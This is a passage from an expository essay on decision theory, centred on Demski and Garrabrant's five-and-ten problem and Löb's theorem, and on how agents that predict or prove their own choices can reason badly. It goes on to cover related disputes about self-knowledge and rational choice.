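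Demski and Garrabrant show that agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities can do even worse. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its surroundings, which give it the amount it takes. The program spends a fixed time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

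If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
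4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own system of logic can prove this.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself.
6. So S has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Every step in the agent's reasoning is valid, and every statement it proves is true. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats "if I take $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth, even though the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

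A different agent could look for proofs of what each act leads to, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the surroundings become harder to predict, so in complicated surroundings the agent may find a misleading proof before the genuine one.

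Giving the agent some doubt about its own choice avoids the division by zero, but it doesn't guarantee sensible estimates. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then behave insanely, with disastrous results. So it keeps going left. The agent may be correct about what would happen if damage made it go right, but that is no reason to avoid the path on the right when the path itself is good.

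One could instead make the agent occasionally take each option at random, at times it can't foresee, so that it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. But an act can have different results when it is unpredictable. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might gain from a single unforeseeable theft, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer would detect a settled habit of stealing and reject them. The results of random acts would therefore mislead an agent about the results of a policy.

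An agent can't identify the right choice from consistency alone either. The forum writer swordsintoploughshares (2018) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* that an agent that believes it will always take the $5 can prove itself right by taking it, and so can one that believes it will always take the $10.

People rarely have this difficulty. Someone who is certain that she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this thought does no harm, because it is still a reason not to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet knows how to describe formally.

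### When more computing time would not help

With enough computing time, the director could learn which combination is best, because the scores don't depend on how long she searches or what she chooses. An extra hour of searching can't make her result worse if she keeps the best combination she has found.

More time would not resolve the contrary offer, because the contradiction arises for an agent that already knows everything it could compute. In the five-and-ten problem, extra time does harm, because it lets the agent find the misleading proof that leads it to take the $5 instead of the $10. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program cannot avoid these problems, because it also knows what the program will make it do. But Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent without logical omniscience can run into them too, if it happens to work out its choice before making it.

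Jane, by contrast, can't observe her own mind accurately enough to know that her probability for rain is ½. She has no long calculation to finish, and knowing this probability would not involve a contradiction. Better introspection might help her, although by Williamson's argument no finite improvement would remove every error.

We can safely assume that the director could know the best option with unlimited computation, but we can't assume this for every finite set of options. The assumption can fail when an option's value depends on the agent's own choice, as it does when other people try to predict that choice. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both want to win can't both predict each other perfectly.

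### What is still in dispute

Researchers could test how well people know their own beliefs by asking them how likely they think an event is, and later comparing the answers with the bets they accept. If the discrepancies were small and rare, Isaacs and Levinstein's problem would be mostly theoretical. Large discrepancies would give people who use standard theory a practical reason to worry. Such data would not settle Williamson's argument, which depends on whether a belief can be knowledge when the agent would have held nearly the same belief in a barely different state where it was false.

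An experiment is unlikely to settle the dispute between standard and self-confident theory, because both sides can agree that Hal would win more money with the self-confident program. They disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should identify the way of choosing that would serve an agent best or provide advice that the agent can see a reason to follow.

It would help to resolve the dispute over self-prediction if we could measure people's probabilities for their own acts without giving them a reason to act. Rabinowicz considers a bet that the person forgets as soon as she takes it, so that it can't affect what she does. This could work for acts she will choose later, but if she has to decide on the bet and the act at the same moment, she has no time to forget. Without such a measure, much of the disagreement probably depends on what one calls a belief, as Liu and Price say.

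The five-and-ten problem is the most likely to get a definite answer, because it is partly mathematical. A solution would define what would happen if an agent took an option that it can prove it won't take. It would also have to show that an agent using this definition takes the $10 however long it searches, and chooses sensibly when others, such as the interviewer, can predict it. Demski and Garrabrant say that most existing accounts of "what would have happened" don't apply here, because they don't cover logically impossible suppositions.
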